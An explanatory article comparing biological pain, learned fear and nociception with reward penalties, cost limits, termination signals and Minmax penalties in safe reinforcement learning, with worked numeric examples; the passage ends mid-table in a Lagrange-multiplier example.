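# What biological pain and fear suggest about building harm-avoidance signals into artificial agents

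## What are pain, learned fear and constraint signals?

Animals avoid injury mainly through pain and fear. Pain occurs during damage or the threat of it. Learned fear comes earlier. After an animal has experienced a harm once, it reacts to whatever came before that harm, so it can get away in time if the harm threatens again. Engineers face a similar problem with artificial agents, which are programs or robots that choose their own actions. Many of these agents learn by trial and error from a numerical score, and they will drive off a ledge or burn out a motor if that raises the score. Engineers therefore add a constraint signal, an extra number or rule that marks some outcomes as harmful. They may subtract points for harm, cap the amount of harm, or cut off the agent's future score after harm occurs.

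Animals relied on pain and fear long before engineers wrote constraint signals, and AI safety, the field concerned with preventing harm from AI systems, might learn something from how pain and fear work. How much it can learn depends on details that everyday words, especially "pain" and "fear", tend to leave unclear.

### A hand on a hot stove

Nociception is the detection of actual or imminent tissue damage. When a child touches a hot stove, nerve endings called nociceptors, which respond to dangerous heat, pressure or chemicals, send a signal to the spinal cord and back out to the muscles, which pull the arm away. Heat nociceptors usually fire before damage begins. *Facets and mechanisms of adaptive pain behavior* (Morrison, Perini and Dunham, 2013) puts their firing threshold at about 38 to 42°C, while proteins in the tissue start to break down at about 45°C. A firing nociceptor is therefore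 evidence of a risk of damage, and because it fires early, some of its warnings are false alarms.

The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) currently defines pain as an "unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" that is associated with actual or potential tissue damage, or that resembles such an experience (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020, *The Revised IASP definition of pain*). The notes to the definition add that pain cannot be inferred from activity in sensory neurons alone.

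Nociception can occur without pain, and pain can occur without nociception. *Nociception versus Pain*, a page from the University of California, San Francisco, gives the example of a patient under general anesthesia whose heart rate and blood pressure rise during surgery, which is nociception without pain. After a stroke, some people feel pain without any nociception. Even in people who are awake, the withdrawal reflex can occur without pain. In *Investigations into an overlooked early component of painful nociceptive withdrawal reflex responses*, Thorell, Ydrefors and colleagues (2023) applied electrical pulses to the soles of 40 women's feet and looked for a response in the leg muscle 50 to 150 milliseconds later. The women rated 63 of the 445 reflexes, about 14%, as not painful.

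Nociception in this functional sense is fairly easy to build into a machine. *A hybrid sensory feedback system for thermal nociceptive warning and protection* describes a prosthetic hand with a heat sensor and an artificial withdrawal reflex. With the reflex on, the hand acted after 0.75 seconds, compared with a median of 1.32 seconds when wearers had to open it themselves by tensing a muscle. But this kind of reflex doesn't change later behavior. The hand would close on the same hot object a minute later, whereas the child, whose pain outlasts the reflex, will behave differently the next day.

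### Learned fear, avoidance and extinction

The next day, the child sees the stove glowing red and draws back before touching it. This is learned fear, a defensive response to a cue that has come to predict harm. Unlike the pain, which required a burn, it can occur when the child only sees the glow.

Psychologists produce learned fear in the laboratory by Pavlovian conditioning. *Coming to terms with fear* (LeDoux, 2014) describes the usual procedure, in which the experimenter pairs a neutral cue, often a tone, with a harmful outcome, typically a mild electric shock. Afterwards the tone alone makes a rat freeze and changes its heart rate and blood pressure. Animals acquire the response quickly and often keep it for life.

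The standard account of such learning rests on prediction error, the difference between what happened and what the animal expected. Yamamori and Robinson (2023), in *Computational perspectives on human fear and anxiety*, set out its best-known form, the Rescorla-Wagner rule:

new expectation = old expectation + α × (outcome − old expectation)

The learning rate α, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much of each surprise the learner adds to its expectation. If a burn scores −1, no burn scores 0 and α is 0.3, a child who starts with an expectation of 0 moves to −0.3 after one burn, −0.51 after two, −0.66 after three and −0.76 after four. The expectation changes less each time because each burn is less of a surprise. The rule also explains an effect called blocking. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* describes how, when one cue already predicts the outcome, the learner learns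 little about a second cue added later. If the smell of hot metal already predicts the burn, the child learns almost nothing about a warning light added later.

People do not learn equally from good and bad surprises. In *Different brain systems support learning from received and avoided pain* (Jepma, Roy and colleagues, 2022), 83 volunteers chose 144 times between two options, each with a changing chance of painful heat on the leg. They switched options after 46.6% of painful trials and only 5.4% of painless ones. For volunteers who took a placebo, the best-fitting model had a learning rate of 0.72 for pain and 0.32 for its absence. At those rates, one painful trial raises the expected chance of pain from 0 to 0.72, and three painless trials then lower it to about 0.23. If both rates were 0.72, those three trials would lower it to 0.02. The asymmetry was weaker in an earlier group of 23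 people, and two drugs, levodopa and naltrexone, removed it by raising the learning rate for avoided pain. An engineer could easily give an artificial agent different learning rates for harm and its absence.

Fear of the stove is a reaction to a cue, but walking along the far wall of the kitchen to avoid it is an action, which the child learns from its consequences. *Pain, decisions, and actions* (Wiech and Tracey, 2013) summarizes an old theory in which the child's fear subsides when the child keeps away, and this relief rewards the avoidance and strengthens the habit. A child who always keeps away also never finds out that the stove is usually cold, which is why Wiech and Tracey call avoidance "particularly resistant to extinction".

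Extinction is the decline of learned fear when the cue comes repeatedly without the harm. *The amygdala* defines it as a new memory that inhibits the old one and leaves it in place, and extinguished fear can return. The Rescorla-Wagner rule is wrong on this point because it treats extinction as erasing the original learning. Under the rule, four encounters with a glowing but harmless stove would bring the child's expectation from −0.76 back to −0.18, and further ones would bring it close to zero.

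### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns what to do from a numerical reward. *Forward and reverse engineering the pain system* (2025) describes how neuroscientists used reinforcement learning in the late 1990s to model the brain's response to reward, and soon afterwards to model how people learn to predict pain.

Suppose a small robot vacuums the upper floor of a house. At each step, its state includes its position, battery charge and sensor readings, and it takes an action, such as rolling forward or turning. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how the environment then returns a reward and a new state, and the agent, here the robot, acts again. The reward might be 1 point for every step of cleaning. The robot's policy is the rule that selects an action in each state, and training changes the policy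 to increase total reward.

Later rewards count for less in an agent's total reward. For each step of delay, the designer multiplies the reward by a discount factor, γ, which is a number just below 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps away counts as 7.29 now. The value of a state or an action is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from it. If a robot keeps earning 1 point a step, the value at the same γ is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10. With γ at 0.99, the value is 100.

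The agent learns values from prediction errors, much as the child learns about the stove. After each step, it shifts its estimate for the state it just left toward the reward it received plus the discounted value of the state it reached. Low values therefore spread backward to earlier states. If the top of the stairs acquires a low value, the landing that leads there loses value too, and the robot can turn away before it reaches the edge. But someone has to supply a penalty for falling, because points for cleaning contain no information about stairs. An agent that learns purely by trial and error must also fall, at least in simulation, before it can learn to avoid falling.

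### Three ways to keep a robot off the stairs

Suppose an unusually dirty patch lies beside the top step. Cleaning it earns 5 extra points but carries a 1 in 10 chance of a fall.

A penalty is a negative number added to the reward when something harmful happens. It is the closest counterpart to pain, a word that Raja and colleagues trace to the Latin *poena*, a penalty or punishment. Suppose the designer sets the penalty for a fall at 20 points, and someone carries the robot back upstairs to resume work after each fall. With a one-in-ten chance of falling, visiting the patch loses 2 points on average and gains 5, so a well-trained robot goes to the edge. A penalty above 50 would keep it away from this patch but not necessarily from a dirtier one, where the gain is larger, and choosing the number is a separate problem.

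A cost limit keeps harm out of the reward altogether. The agent maximizes reward while a separate count of harm must stay under a set bound. Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process, and *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists it among the most popular ways to pose the problem, partly because the harm count has the same mathematical form as value and so suits existing algorithms. In symbols:

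maximize E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, cₜ the cost, d the limit, and E the average over many runs. *Safety Modulation* (2025) sets the cost at 1 for each safety violation. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) allows several costs, each with its own limit, so a designer could count falls separately from collisions. The formulation is still used, for instance in *SGPC* (November 2026), a training method.

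Suppose the robot's limit is one fall in twenty days on average, ignoring discounting. A daily trip to the dirty patch would cause one fall in ten days, so the robot may make the trip at most every other day, whether the patch is worth 5 points or 5,000. But an agent that maximizes reward will make as many trips as the limit allows if the dust is worth collecting. The limit also applies only to the average, so it doesn't guarantee that the robot won't fall on a given day.

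A termination signal is a rule that cuts off the agent's future reward when it breaks a constraint. The designer doesn't have to choose a penalty for the fall, because the robot loses whatever it would have earned afterwards. With the discount factor γ at 0.9, later steps are worth 9 points, so a 1 in 10 chance of losing them lowers the robot's expected reward by 0.9 points, and it goes for the dust. With γ at 0.99, later steps are worth 99 points, so the same risk lowers its expected reward by 9.9 points, and it stays away, even though the stairs are no more dangerous. A designer can also make the cut partial. If one wheel slightly over the edge counts as a 30% chance of termination, the training calculation multiplies all later reward by 0.7, though the robot carries on.

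### Persistence, generalization and reward override

Three properties allow a direct comparison between these signals and their biological counterparts.

Persistence is how long avoidance lasts once the agent no longer experiences the harm. It matters because successful avoidance stops the agent from gathering new evidence of the harm. If a robot has kept off the stairs for a year and is still learning from its experience, a year without falls may weaken its avoidance. Avoidance can also last too long. Wiech and Tracey report that the degree of avoidance in patients with chronic pain strongly predicts how disabled they become. A robot that still avoids the landing after the owner has fitted a gate leaves the landing uncleaned.

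Generalization is how far avoidance learned in one situation spreads to others. Designers can't train an agent on every staircase, loading dock and open manhole, so its safety in a new place depends on what it treats as similar to the hazards it was trained on. If avoidance spreads too little, a robot can fall at the first unfamiliar drop, and if it spreads too far, the robot can mistake a dark rug for a drop and refuse to cross it.

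Reward override occurs when enough reward leads an agent to accept a harm that the signal was meant to prevent. Animals do this routinely. Wiech and Tracey point out that joint pain that would make a runner cut short a training session might be negligible if the runner were escaping an attacker, and they describe experiments in which volunteers accepted painful stimuli for money. This flexibility is useful to an animal, but it is a weakness in an artificial agent whose mistakes injure other people or cannot be undone, and the weakness grows as the agent gets better at finding large rewards. Resisting override has a drawback, however. *Forward and reverse engineering the pain system* describes simulations in which a built-in bias toward withdrawal made learning safer but reduced the reward collected. This trade-off depends on the difference between the Pavlovian system, which triggers fixed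 responses to cues, and the instrumental system, which learns which actions bring reward.

### Two limits of the comparison

Natural selection shaped pain to help animals leave more surviving offspring, not to make them harmless. An animal that never risked injury for food, a mate or its young would leave few offspring, so animals evolved a readiness to override pain. Pain is also limited to the animal's own injuries, because its nociceptors are in its own body and don't detect the injuries it inflicts on others. A designer who copied pain faithfully would copy both features, and both are wrong for many AI systems.

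The other limit is that pain, as Raja and colleagues define it, is an experience, so a subtraction of 20 points is not pain unless something feels it. A penalty can still share pain's function, which is to change later behavior. That function can be studied separately even in humans. LeDoux cites patients with damage to the hippocampus, a brain region necessary for conscious memory, who acquire conditioned responses normally but cannot recall the conditioning. Patients with damage to the amygdala, where the brain links cue to shock, can recall the conditioning but do not acquire the responses normally. *As soon as there was life, there was danger* (LeDoux, 2022) goes further, arguing that humans inherited from other animals the circuits that detect danger and respond to it, but that felt fear is a product of the cortex. Other emotion researchers reject that division and place the feeling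 in the older circuits too. Either way, "learned fear" can name the defensive response alone, and a robot's avoidance of the stairs can be compared with that response without assuming that the robot is afraid.

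## What does pain do for an agent that has only one body?

A few people never feel pain, and their injuries are the most direct evidence of what pain does for everyone else. Like a robot in service, each of them has only one body, and testing how much strain it can take wears it down.

### People who feel no pain

*An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain* (Cox, Reimann and colleagues, 2006) describes a ten-year-old street performer who put knives through his arms and walked on burning coals. He had died by the age of fourteen, after jumping off the roof of a house. The researchers then examined six children, aged 4 to 14, from three families in northern Pakistan. None had ever felt pain, though all could feel touch, pressure, warmth and cold. All six had badly bitten their lips or tongue in their first four years, and two had lost the front third of the tongue.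 Most had had fractures or bone infections that were noticed only because the child limped or stopped using a limb. In each family, a mutation had disabled a sodium channel that is abundant in the nerve cells that detect harmful stimuli.

The children were of normal intelligence, and the older ones knew which events should hurt. They even pretended to be in pain after football tackles. This knowledge does prevent some injuries. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* describes a British girl who bit her fingers from the age of six months, and adults had taught and reasoned her out of it by the time she was five. But when she broke a bone in her foot at four, she felt no pain that would have revealed the break. Doctors mistook the redness for a skin infection and did not X-ray the foot until weeks later.

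People who cannot feel pain also have to remember what is dangerous at the right moment. *Mutant SCN9A Susceptible to Charcot Neuroarthropathy* describes a 42-year-old man who often burned his fingers on lit cigarettes after he took up smoking, though his parents had noticed his condition when he was small. Yu, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Treatment or Surgical Treatment*, followed a child who came to their clinic with five painless leg fractures in two years. Case reports like these probably overstate the danger, because doctors mostly see the people with bad injuries. Cox and colleagues knew of no increase in early deaths in the three families they studied.

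After years of small injuries, the man's joints swelled, loosened and became deformed in his thirties. Doctors call this a Charcot joint, the gradual destruction of a joint in someone who has lost feeling there. Diabetes is a common cause because it can damage the nerves of the feet. *Diabetic Charcot Foot*, a patient guide from the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons, explains that when weight falls awkwardly on a healthy foot, it hurts, and the person shifts their stance without thinking. A person who feels nothing keeps standing and walking the same way until bones break. Only 25 to 50% of patients can recall a particular injury, so many had no single event to be careful about.

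*Management of hindfoot and ankle in Charcot arthropathy* reports that Charcot foot affects 0.3 to 0.85% of people with type 2 diabetes, that about a quarter of patients have an amputation, and that 30% die within five years. Some of those deaths must be due to the diabetes itself. Doctors disagree about whether the cause is repeated injury that the patient doesn't feel or excess blood flow after damage to the nerves that control the vessels. The man of 42 had no diabetes, which suggests that the absence of pain can cause much of the harm even without diabetes.

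Foot ulcers provide a better test of whether knowledge can protect someone without pain, because a patient under treatment knows about the ulcer and knows that walking on it is harmful. *Rehabilitation for people wearing offloading devices for diabetes-related foot ulcers* includes a study of 49 people with diabetes and nerve damage. Ulcers healed in 16 of the 23 who wore a cast they couldn't remove, but in only 10 of the 26 who wore a removable boot. After four weeks, the boot wearers were taking about 5,900 steps a day and the cast wearers about 3,000. According to *Development and Validation of an Algorithm to Objectively Quantify Adherence*, the boot relieves pressure about as well as the cast, but ulcers heal less well because patients take it off and walk. The study was small, and the difference in steps could be chance, but it fits the other cases. These patients had been told what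 to avoid, but nothing stopped them when they stood up. The cast worked without relying on their judgment. Researchers have also tried artificial pain devices, but these leave the patient with a choice.

### Why pain outlasts the damage

Pain often continues for days or weeks after an injury, when it is too late to prevent the injury itself. It keeps people off a sprained ankle, for example, while the ankle heals. The brain receives only noisy signals from the ankle, so it has to estimate whether the injury is still there.

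Mahajan, Dayan and Seymour (2026), in *Homeostasis after injury*, built a computational model of this problem. In their model the body is either injured or healthy, and the agent can't see which. It holds a belief, b, which is the probability that it is injured, and updates that belief by Bayes' rule after each new sensation. The model treats lasting pain as proportional to b. At each step the agent chooses one of four actions, with these payoffs:

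| Action | If injured | If healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Demanding activity | −400 | +100 |
| Rest | +100 | −100 |
| Probing the injury | −4 | 0 |
| Waiting | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Either activity or rest ends the episode. Probing, such as putting weight on the ankle, gives a fairly clear sensation, while waiting gives a vague one.

Suppose b is 0.5. Activity is then worth −150 on average and rest is worth 0. If the agent knew its true state, it could earn 100 either way, by resting when injured and being active when healthy. A probe loses only 2 points on average at that belief, so several probes are well worth making. This is the model's explanation of why people press a bruise or bend a sore back although it hurts. The payoffs also make the agent cautious: if it had to choose at once, it would rest whenever it put the chance of injury above 29%, because activity while injured loses so many points.

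The same caution can keep pain going after an injury has healed. Mahajan and colleagues simulated an agent that had healed but was still unsure whether it had, and varied the penalty for probing while injured. At a penalty of 4, the agent probed, learned that it was healthy and went back to activity. At a penalty of 16, it preferred to wait. Given the model's noise figures, roughly 36 waits provide as much information as one probe, so the belief in an injury lingered, the pain continued, and more of the simulated episodes ended in needless rest. The agent's reasoning was sound, but because it expected pain, it avoided the probes that would have shown it was healthy. *Forward and reverse engineering the pain system* calls this the information restriction hypothesis.

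Pain can also outlast an injury because the agent starts with the wrong belief. A healthy agent that begins almost certain it is injured needs much more evidence to change its mind. Conversely, an injured agent that starts out confident it is healthy does more painful probing before it rests.

The researchers have not yet fitted these simulations to patient data. They chose the payoffs somewhat arbitrarily, and the simulated injury neither heals nor worsens during an episode. The model does show that long-lasting protection can come from sensible decisions based on poor information. A robot that estimated its own damage in this way could fall into the same state, and the obvious remedy is a low-risk way to check for damage, such as a test at low load.

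People also learn from pain how to relieve it. In *The control of tonic pain by active relief learning*, Zhang, Mano and colleagues (2018) kept a patch of skin on volunteers' left arms at about 44°C, which hurt continuously, and let them learn which choices brought relief. In the first experiment, 19 people saw one of two images and pressed a left or right button. For one image, one button brought relief 80% of the time and the other 20%. For the other image, the chances were 60% and 40%. Relief was a 13°C drop for four seconds. In the second experiment, another 23 people chose among three images whose chances of bringing relief drifted between 20% and 80%, so they had to keep learning.

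In both experiments, a simple reinforcement learning model based on prediction errors explained the choices better than the alternatives, including a rule of repeating a choice after relief and switching after failure. People also rated the same heat as less painful when recent outcomes had been hard to predict, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as the brain reducing pain while there is something to learn about relief. The effect was weak in the first experiment, with an average correlation of about −0.18, but it appeared again in the second. Average ratings were the same when people merely pressed the button that the screen indicated, so control alone didn't reduce pain.

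This result does not quite fit the injury model. Mahajan and colleagues equate lasting pain with the agent's belief that it is injured, but they accept that if gathering information lowers lasting pain, the value of the agent's situation would match the pain better than the belief does. The relief experiments suggest that value is the better match, although the volunteers had no injury and were uncertain about relief instead. On either account, a fixed penalty for damage would be a poor copy of lasting pain, because the level of pain also depends on what the sufferer believes and can still find out.

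### A signal, a ceiling and a memory

*Nociception as a Control Primitive* (Maass, 2026) studies an agent that must protect a body whose durability it doesn't know. In each simulated life, the body starts intact and loses condition with every period of work. The loss equals the wear caused by the work divided by the body's wear resistance, a number hidden from the agent, so a body with twice the resistance lasts about twice as long under the same work. The agent can't measure this number safely, because a tough body and a fragile one give different readings only after both have worn. It also can't learn by trial and error over many lives, because its program is fixed before each life begins and isn't retrained during it.

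The main simulation concerns a floor layer's knee, between the ages of 16 and 65. The worker divides each year among eight kinds of work that differ in how much they produce and how much they load the knee. Laying floors on one's knees produces the most and wears the joint. The worker has three pieces of equipment:

- A signal reports the strain of each kind of work, but only while the worker is doing it. It is the load of the work multiplied by a sensitivity that grows as the knee wears, so the same job hurts more in a worn knee.
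- A ceiling limits how much felt strain the worker will plan for. Maass derived it from the stress at which knee cartilage begins to fail.
- A memory stores the strain last felt in each kind of work. A forgetting rate, v, sets how fast the entry fades once the worker stops doing that work.

Each year the worker solves a small optimization problem:

maximize Σ aⱼ ŷⱼ subject to Σ aⱼ ĉⱼ ≤ τ

Here aⱼ is the share of the year spent on work j, ŷⱼ is what the worker expects it to produce, ĉⱼ is the strain the worker expects to feel, and τ is the ceiling. This has the same form as a cost limit, except that the worker has to learn the costs by feeling them. The worker expects zero strain from work they have never done.

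That zero leads the worker to choose jobs that cause too much strain. Suppose the worker does one kind of work a year and the ceiling is 0.38. Laying floors produces 100 and causes a strain of 0.60, carpet produces 90 and causes 0.50, and screed, the smooth layer beneath a floor, produces 75 and causes 0.35. (The output figures are Maass's, and the strains are invented for the example.) In the first year nothing has hurt yet, so the worker lays floors and feels 0.60. In the second year floors are over the ceiling, so the worker moves to carpet, which produces the most among the jobs still expected to cause no strain. Carpet causes 0.50, which is also over the ceiling.

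In the third year, the worker's choice depends on memory. A worker who remembers the pain readings from both floors and carpet rules out both jobs, tries screed, finds it tolerable and stays. A worker who remembers only last year's reading knows that carpet hurts but counts floors as painless again. Floors also pay the most, so the worker returns to them. The next year floors hurt and carpet seems painless, and the cycle repeats for the rest of the career. The pain signal stops when the harmful work stops, so a worker who has forgotten the pain assumes the work is safe.

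A worker who forgets everything, including last year's strain reading, never leaves the floors. The worker makes each year's plan after forgetting the previous year's reading and before getting the new one, so the ceiling never applies. Maass ran this case on 1,000 bodies and found that the signal added nothing to their working lives. The experimenter sets the forgetting rate in this model, whereas neural networks can forget as a side effect of further training.

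The full comparison used 2,000 simulated bodies, each living the same life under each arrangement:

| What the worker has | Working life ends at | Career output | Times heavy work resumed | Share of last working years on gentle work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 55.2 | 33.7 | 7.3 | 0% |
| Signal, last year's reading only | 56.2 | 34.3 | 6.6 | 1% |
| Signal and memory | 59.6 | 36.1 | 0 | 36% |

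Without the signal, changes in the joint's ability to do heavy work cause the worker to resume it, so the 7.3 in the first row doesn't count decisions. The result in the second row ranges from 55.7 to 56.2, depending on how the program breaks ties. The table shows the highest value, so memory accounts for at least 3.4 of the 4.4 years gained. With the signal and memory, about 69% of bodies worked longer and none stopped earlier, but 23% produced less over their careers.

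A worker who spared the knee from the first day lasted even longer, to 61.5, with no signal at all, but that worker already knew which work was gentle. The agents that Maass trained over many simulated lives had learned something similar, and for them signal and memory together added only 0.65 years and slightly reduced output. The patients also had the knowledge and got hurt anyway, but a patient in a removable boot has to follow the schedule every day, whereas the simulation applies it automatically, as a cast that can't come off would.

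A pain signal and memory can become harmful when an outside rule limits the load. When Maass capped kneeling for every worker, those with the signal and memory retired about a year earlier on average than those without, and 44% of bodies lost working time. According to Maass, this isn't a fair test because floor layers' observed kneeling time already reflects the pain they feel. The result still matters for robots, because an operator who can limit the load directly may not need a pain-like signal for that purpose.

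These results depend on a simulated world that one researcher, Maass, built. He reports that every bug he fixed left the effect the same size or larger, which is also what one would expect if his debugging were biased toward the result he wanted. He therefore used data from outside the model, disability pensions among 325,549 Swedish construction workers, to set how severely wear limits the knee. That comparison could have counted against his result.

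### Where memory helped machines and where it did not

Maass tested the same signal and memory on three kinds of machine. The first was a fleet in which every machine has a hidden defect that makes one of eight classes of work dangerous for it. All eight classes earn about the same reward. After a machine's first incident, the risk of another rises fourteenfold, a figure taken from records of failing computer disks, and the machine is lost at its third incident. Agents trained with both the signal and the memory lost 15% of their machines. Those without the signal lost 55%, and those without the memory lost 53%. An agent without the memory still receives the signal during an incident, but a few steps later it has no reason to treat that class of work differently from the others.

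These figures understate how hard the protection was to learn, because they come from training without an added source of randomness. With it, the median loss was 0.38, and even without it, fewer than half of the training runs brought losses below 0.15. When Maass used a different training method, agents without the memory also reached zero losses, apparently because they could read their own recent actions and use them as a record. So the agent needs some way to retain information about the danger, but not necessarily a dedicated memory component.

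In the second case, a robot that lifts patients, adding memory to the signal shortened service by about 34 months. The robot served 51 months with no signal, 323 with the signal alone and 289 with signal and memory. Unlike the floor layer, it could calculate the strain of any task from readings at its motors, including tasks it had never tried. It moved straight to its gentlest activity, so it had nothing to gain from remembering which activities strained it. Memory only made it spare itself beyond the point where doing so extended its service. When Maass gave the floor layer estimates for untried work, memory helped it less too, and the benefit shrank as the estimates improved.

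The third machine was a rover whose load fully determines how it wears. Caution alone added 181.2 months to its life, and caution with the signal added 195.8. The order in which its parts wear is clear from the first month, so later readings add little new information.

### When does such a signal pay?

Maass uses these cases and a simple mathematical model to derive three necessary conditions for a signal with memory to be useful. The threat must be unpredictable for the individual, easy to avoid once felt, and seriously harmful if ignored. He proves that the signal is useless if any of these conditions fails, but not that it always helps when all three hold.

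The rover fails on unpredictability. If every unit wears in the same way, the designer can write the schedule in advance. The other two conditions come down to one comparison in the model. Let c be the output an agent gives up at each step by switching to safer work, L the cost of an incident, p the chance of an incident at each step on the safer work, and p⁺ the higher chance if it carries on with the risky work after a first incident. Switching pays if

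c < (p⁺ − p) × L

With p at 1%, p⁺ at 14% and L at 100 points, the agent should switch if the safer work reduces its reward by less than 13 points a step. It must also have more reward to gain by surviving, because an agent that has already collected all the reward it can get loses nothing by wearing itself out.

Walking in new boots is an everyday test of the three conditions. The threat is unpredictable because nobody can tell in the shop exactly where a boot will rub. Avoiding it is easy at home if there is another pair to wear, but not halfway up a mountain. For most people, ignoring a blister does little harm because it heals within days, so the pain is more of a nuisance than a benefit. For someone with diabetes, a blister can turn into an ulcer and end in amputation. That person meets all three conditions at home, but may be unable to feel the boot rubbing.

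For the vacuuming robot, stairs don't meet the conditions, because a fall is equally dangerous for every robot of that model and the designer knows this beforehand. A fixed rule or a drop sensor is enough, and no robot should need to fall first. A faulty wheel motor that overheats on thick rugs does meet them. Only some robots have the fault, and neither the maker nor the owner knows which ones. The robot can easily leave the rug until last or cross it slowly, and a burned-out motor would end its working life. A heat signal should be useful here, and if the robot can't predict the heat before it drives onto a rug, it also needs to remember which rugs caused it. In a house carpeted throughout, the signal would be just as informative, but avoiding the heat would mean not cleaning at all.

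## How large must a penalty be to prevent harm?

A heat signal protects a faulty wheel motor only if it is strong enough to make the robot leave the rug. If the signal is a penalty, the designer has to choose its size, and a size that works for one task may fail for another.

### A penalty works as a price

Suppose a delivery robot can take a shortcut that gains 1 point but causes harm with probability 0.01. If the penalty for harm is 50 points, the expected penalty is 0.5 points, so a well-trained robot takes the shortcut. If the penalty is 200 points, the expected penalty is 2 points, so the robot takes the longer route. If the designer then multiplies the task rewards by ten, perhaps because deliveries have become more valuable, the shortcut gains 10 points. The probability of harm and the expected penalty of 2 points haven't changed, so the robot takes the shortcut again.

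The penalty acts as a price, and the robot pays it whenever the gain is larger. It prevents the harm only if

probability of harm × penalty > gain from taking the risk

The break-even penalty here is 1/0.01 = 100, or 1,000 after the rewards go up. Rare harms need very large penalties. If the shortcut caused harm once in 10,000 trips, the penalty would have to exceed 10,000 to outweigh the original gain of 1 point.

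Delay makes the penalty less effective. If the harm comes 20 steps after the shortcut and the discount factor is 0.9, the robot multiplies the penalty by 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. A penalty of 200 then counts as about 24, and the break-even penalty rises from 100 to about 820. The robot also has to learn the probability of harm from experience. If it tried the shortcut 100 times, it would have a 37% chance of causing no harm and so having no reason to avoid the shortcut, however large the penalty.

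Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) proved in *Safe Value Functions* that, for systems without randomness, some finite penalty always makes the best policy a safe one wherever safety is possible, and that any larger penalty does too. The penalty must also keep the agent out of states that make later failure unavoidable, such as driving toward a wall too fast to brake in time. Designers usually can't calculate the smallest sufficient penalty, because it depends on the rewards, the discount factor and how the system moves.

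A penalty can also be too large. If every delivery carries a one-in-a-million chance of harm and a parked robot harms nobody, a penalty of a billion points lowers the robot's score by an average of 1,000 points per trip, so it stays parked. Massiani and colleagues warn that even without randomness, very large penalties can make an agent explore poorly and cause numerical problems in training.

### The Minmax penalty

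Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024), in *ROSARL*, looked for the smallest penalty that makes an agent as safe as it can be, whatever its task rewards. They call this the Minmax penalty. Their theory covers tasks that finish in either a safe or an unsafe end state, and the penalty replaces the reward for entering an unsafe one. It uses two properties of the environment:

- The diameter, D, is the largest expected number of steps before the task ends, from the worst starting state and under any policy that does eventually finish.
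- The controllability, C, is the smallest difference that switching policies can make to the probability of ending safely, leaving out switches that make no difference.

If R_MIN and R_MAX are the lowest and highest task rewards, the threshold is

min{R_MIN, (R_MIN − R_MAX) × D/C}

By the theorem, if the reward for every unsafe end state is below this threshold, every optimal policy has the lowest achievable probability of harm, for any task rewards between R_MIN and R_MAX. In the proof, a dangerous policy gains at most (R_MAX − R_MIN) × D, by earning R_MAX instead of R_MIN at every step, and raises the probability of harm by at least C. Dividing the maximum gain by C gives a penalty large enough to offset that gain.

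For example, in a chain of four states, a robot can step from the start directly into an unsafe end state, or to a middle state and then to a safe end state. Task rewards lie between −1 and 0. The longest route has two steps, so D = 2. The robot's choice changes the probability of ending safely from 0 to 1, so C = 1. The threshold is min{−1, (−1 − 0) × 2/1} = −2. If each step earns −1 and harm earns −1.5, the robot chooses harm, because ending the task sooner gives it −1.5 instead of the safe route's −2. If harm earns −2.5, the robot takes the safe route.

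The shortcut shows the effect of giving the agent less control. With rewards between 0 and 1, D = 2 and C = 0.01, the threshold is −200, twice the break-even penalty. If the longest route had 200 steps, the threshold would be −20,000, even if the shortcut still gained only 1 point, because the formula covers every set of rewards in the range. The threshold is also proportional to that range, so multiplying the rewards by ten multiplies the threshold by ten.

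The formula can therefore give a much larger penalty than a particular task needs. Nangue Tasse and colleagues show that D and C give only bounds on the exact Minmax penalty, and that estimating it accurately is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large problem. In their experiments, the agent instead estimated a penalty from the values it learned during training.

They first tested this in a small grid where the agent had to reach a goal without stepping into lava. They tried fixed penalties between 0 and −5. With small penalties, the agent kept walking into the lava, and with large ones, it took longer to learn. The learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well. The researchers then made the agent slip by sometimes replacing its chosen action with a random one. As slips became more frequent, the learned penalty grew and the agent took longer, safer routes. Failures still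 became more common, because the agent started right beside the lava and no penalty could stop it from slipping.

The harder test used a version of Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, in which a robot steers to a goal among hazards and touching one ends the run. The comparison included two methods that set a limit on expected harm. A Lagrangian method adjusts the weight of a penalty for harm during training, while Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) restricts each training update to keep expected harm near the limit. Even with the limit at zero, both still failed relatively often because they learned short, risky routes that earned a lot of reward. The agent with the Minmax penalty failed far less often but also collected less reward. In the original Safety Gym task, where a run continues after the robot touches a hazard, this agent was again safer than the others during training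 but struggled to collect reward while avoiding hazards. The theory doesn't cover that case because the harm doesn't end the task.

*An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) presents a later version with a simpler rule. The agent tracks its lowest and highest estimated state values and uses the difference as the penalty. Since values are sums of rewards, the penalty grows along with the rewards, so the designer doesn't have to choose a new penalty after rescaling them. The rule can still set the penalty too low for a rare harm. If the values in the shortcut example ranged from 0 to 50, the penalty would be 50, and the robot would take the shortcut.

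### Cost limits and the price that adjusts itself

A cost limit seems to avoid the choice of price altogether, because the designer sets only an acceptable amount of harm. But most popular algorithms for constrained Markov decision processes turn the limit back into a price. They train the agent to maximize

J − λ × (J_c − d)

where J is the expected total reward, J_c the expected total cost and d the limit. The number λ, which can't fall below zero, is the Lagrange multiplier. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a "learned price of constraint violation". After each round of training, the algorithm updates it:

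new λ = old λ + α × (J_c − d)

The step size α sets how fast the price moves. Harm above the limit raises the price, and harm below the limit lowers it.

Suppose the robot has 100 chances to take the shortcut in each round. If it takes all of them, it causes one harm on average. The limit is 0.2 harms per round, α is 60 and λ starts at 0. The robot takes the shortcut whenever λ is below the break-even value of 100.

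| Round | Price λ | Shortcuts taken | Expected harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| 2 | 48 | 100 | 1 |
| 3 | 96 | 100 | 1 |
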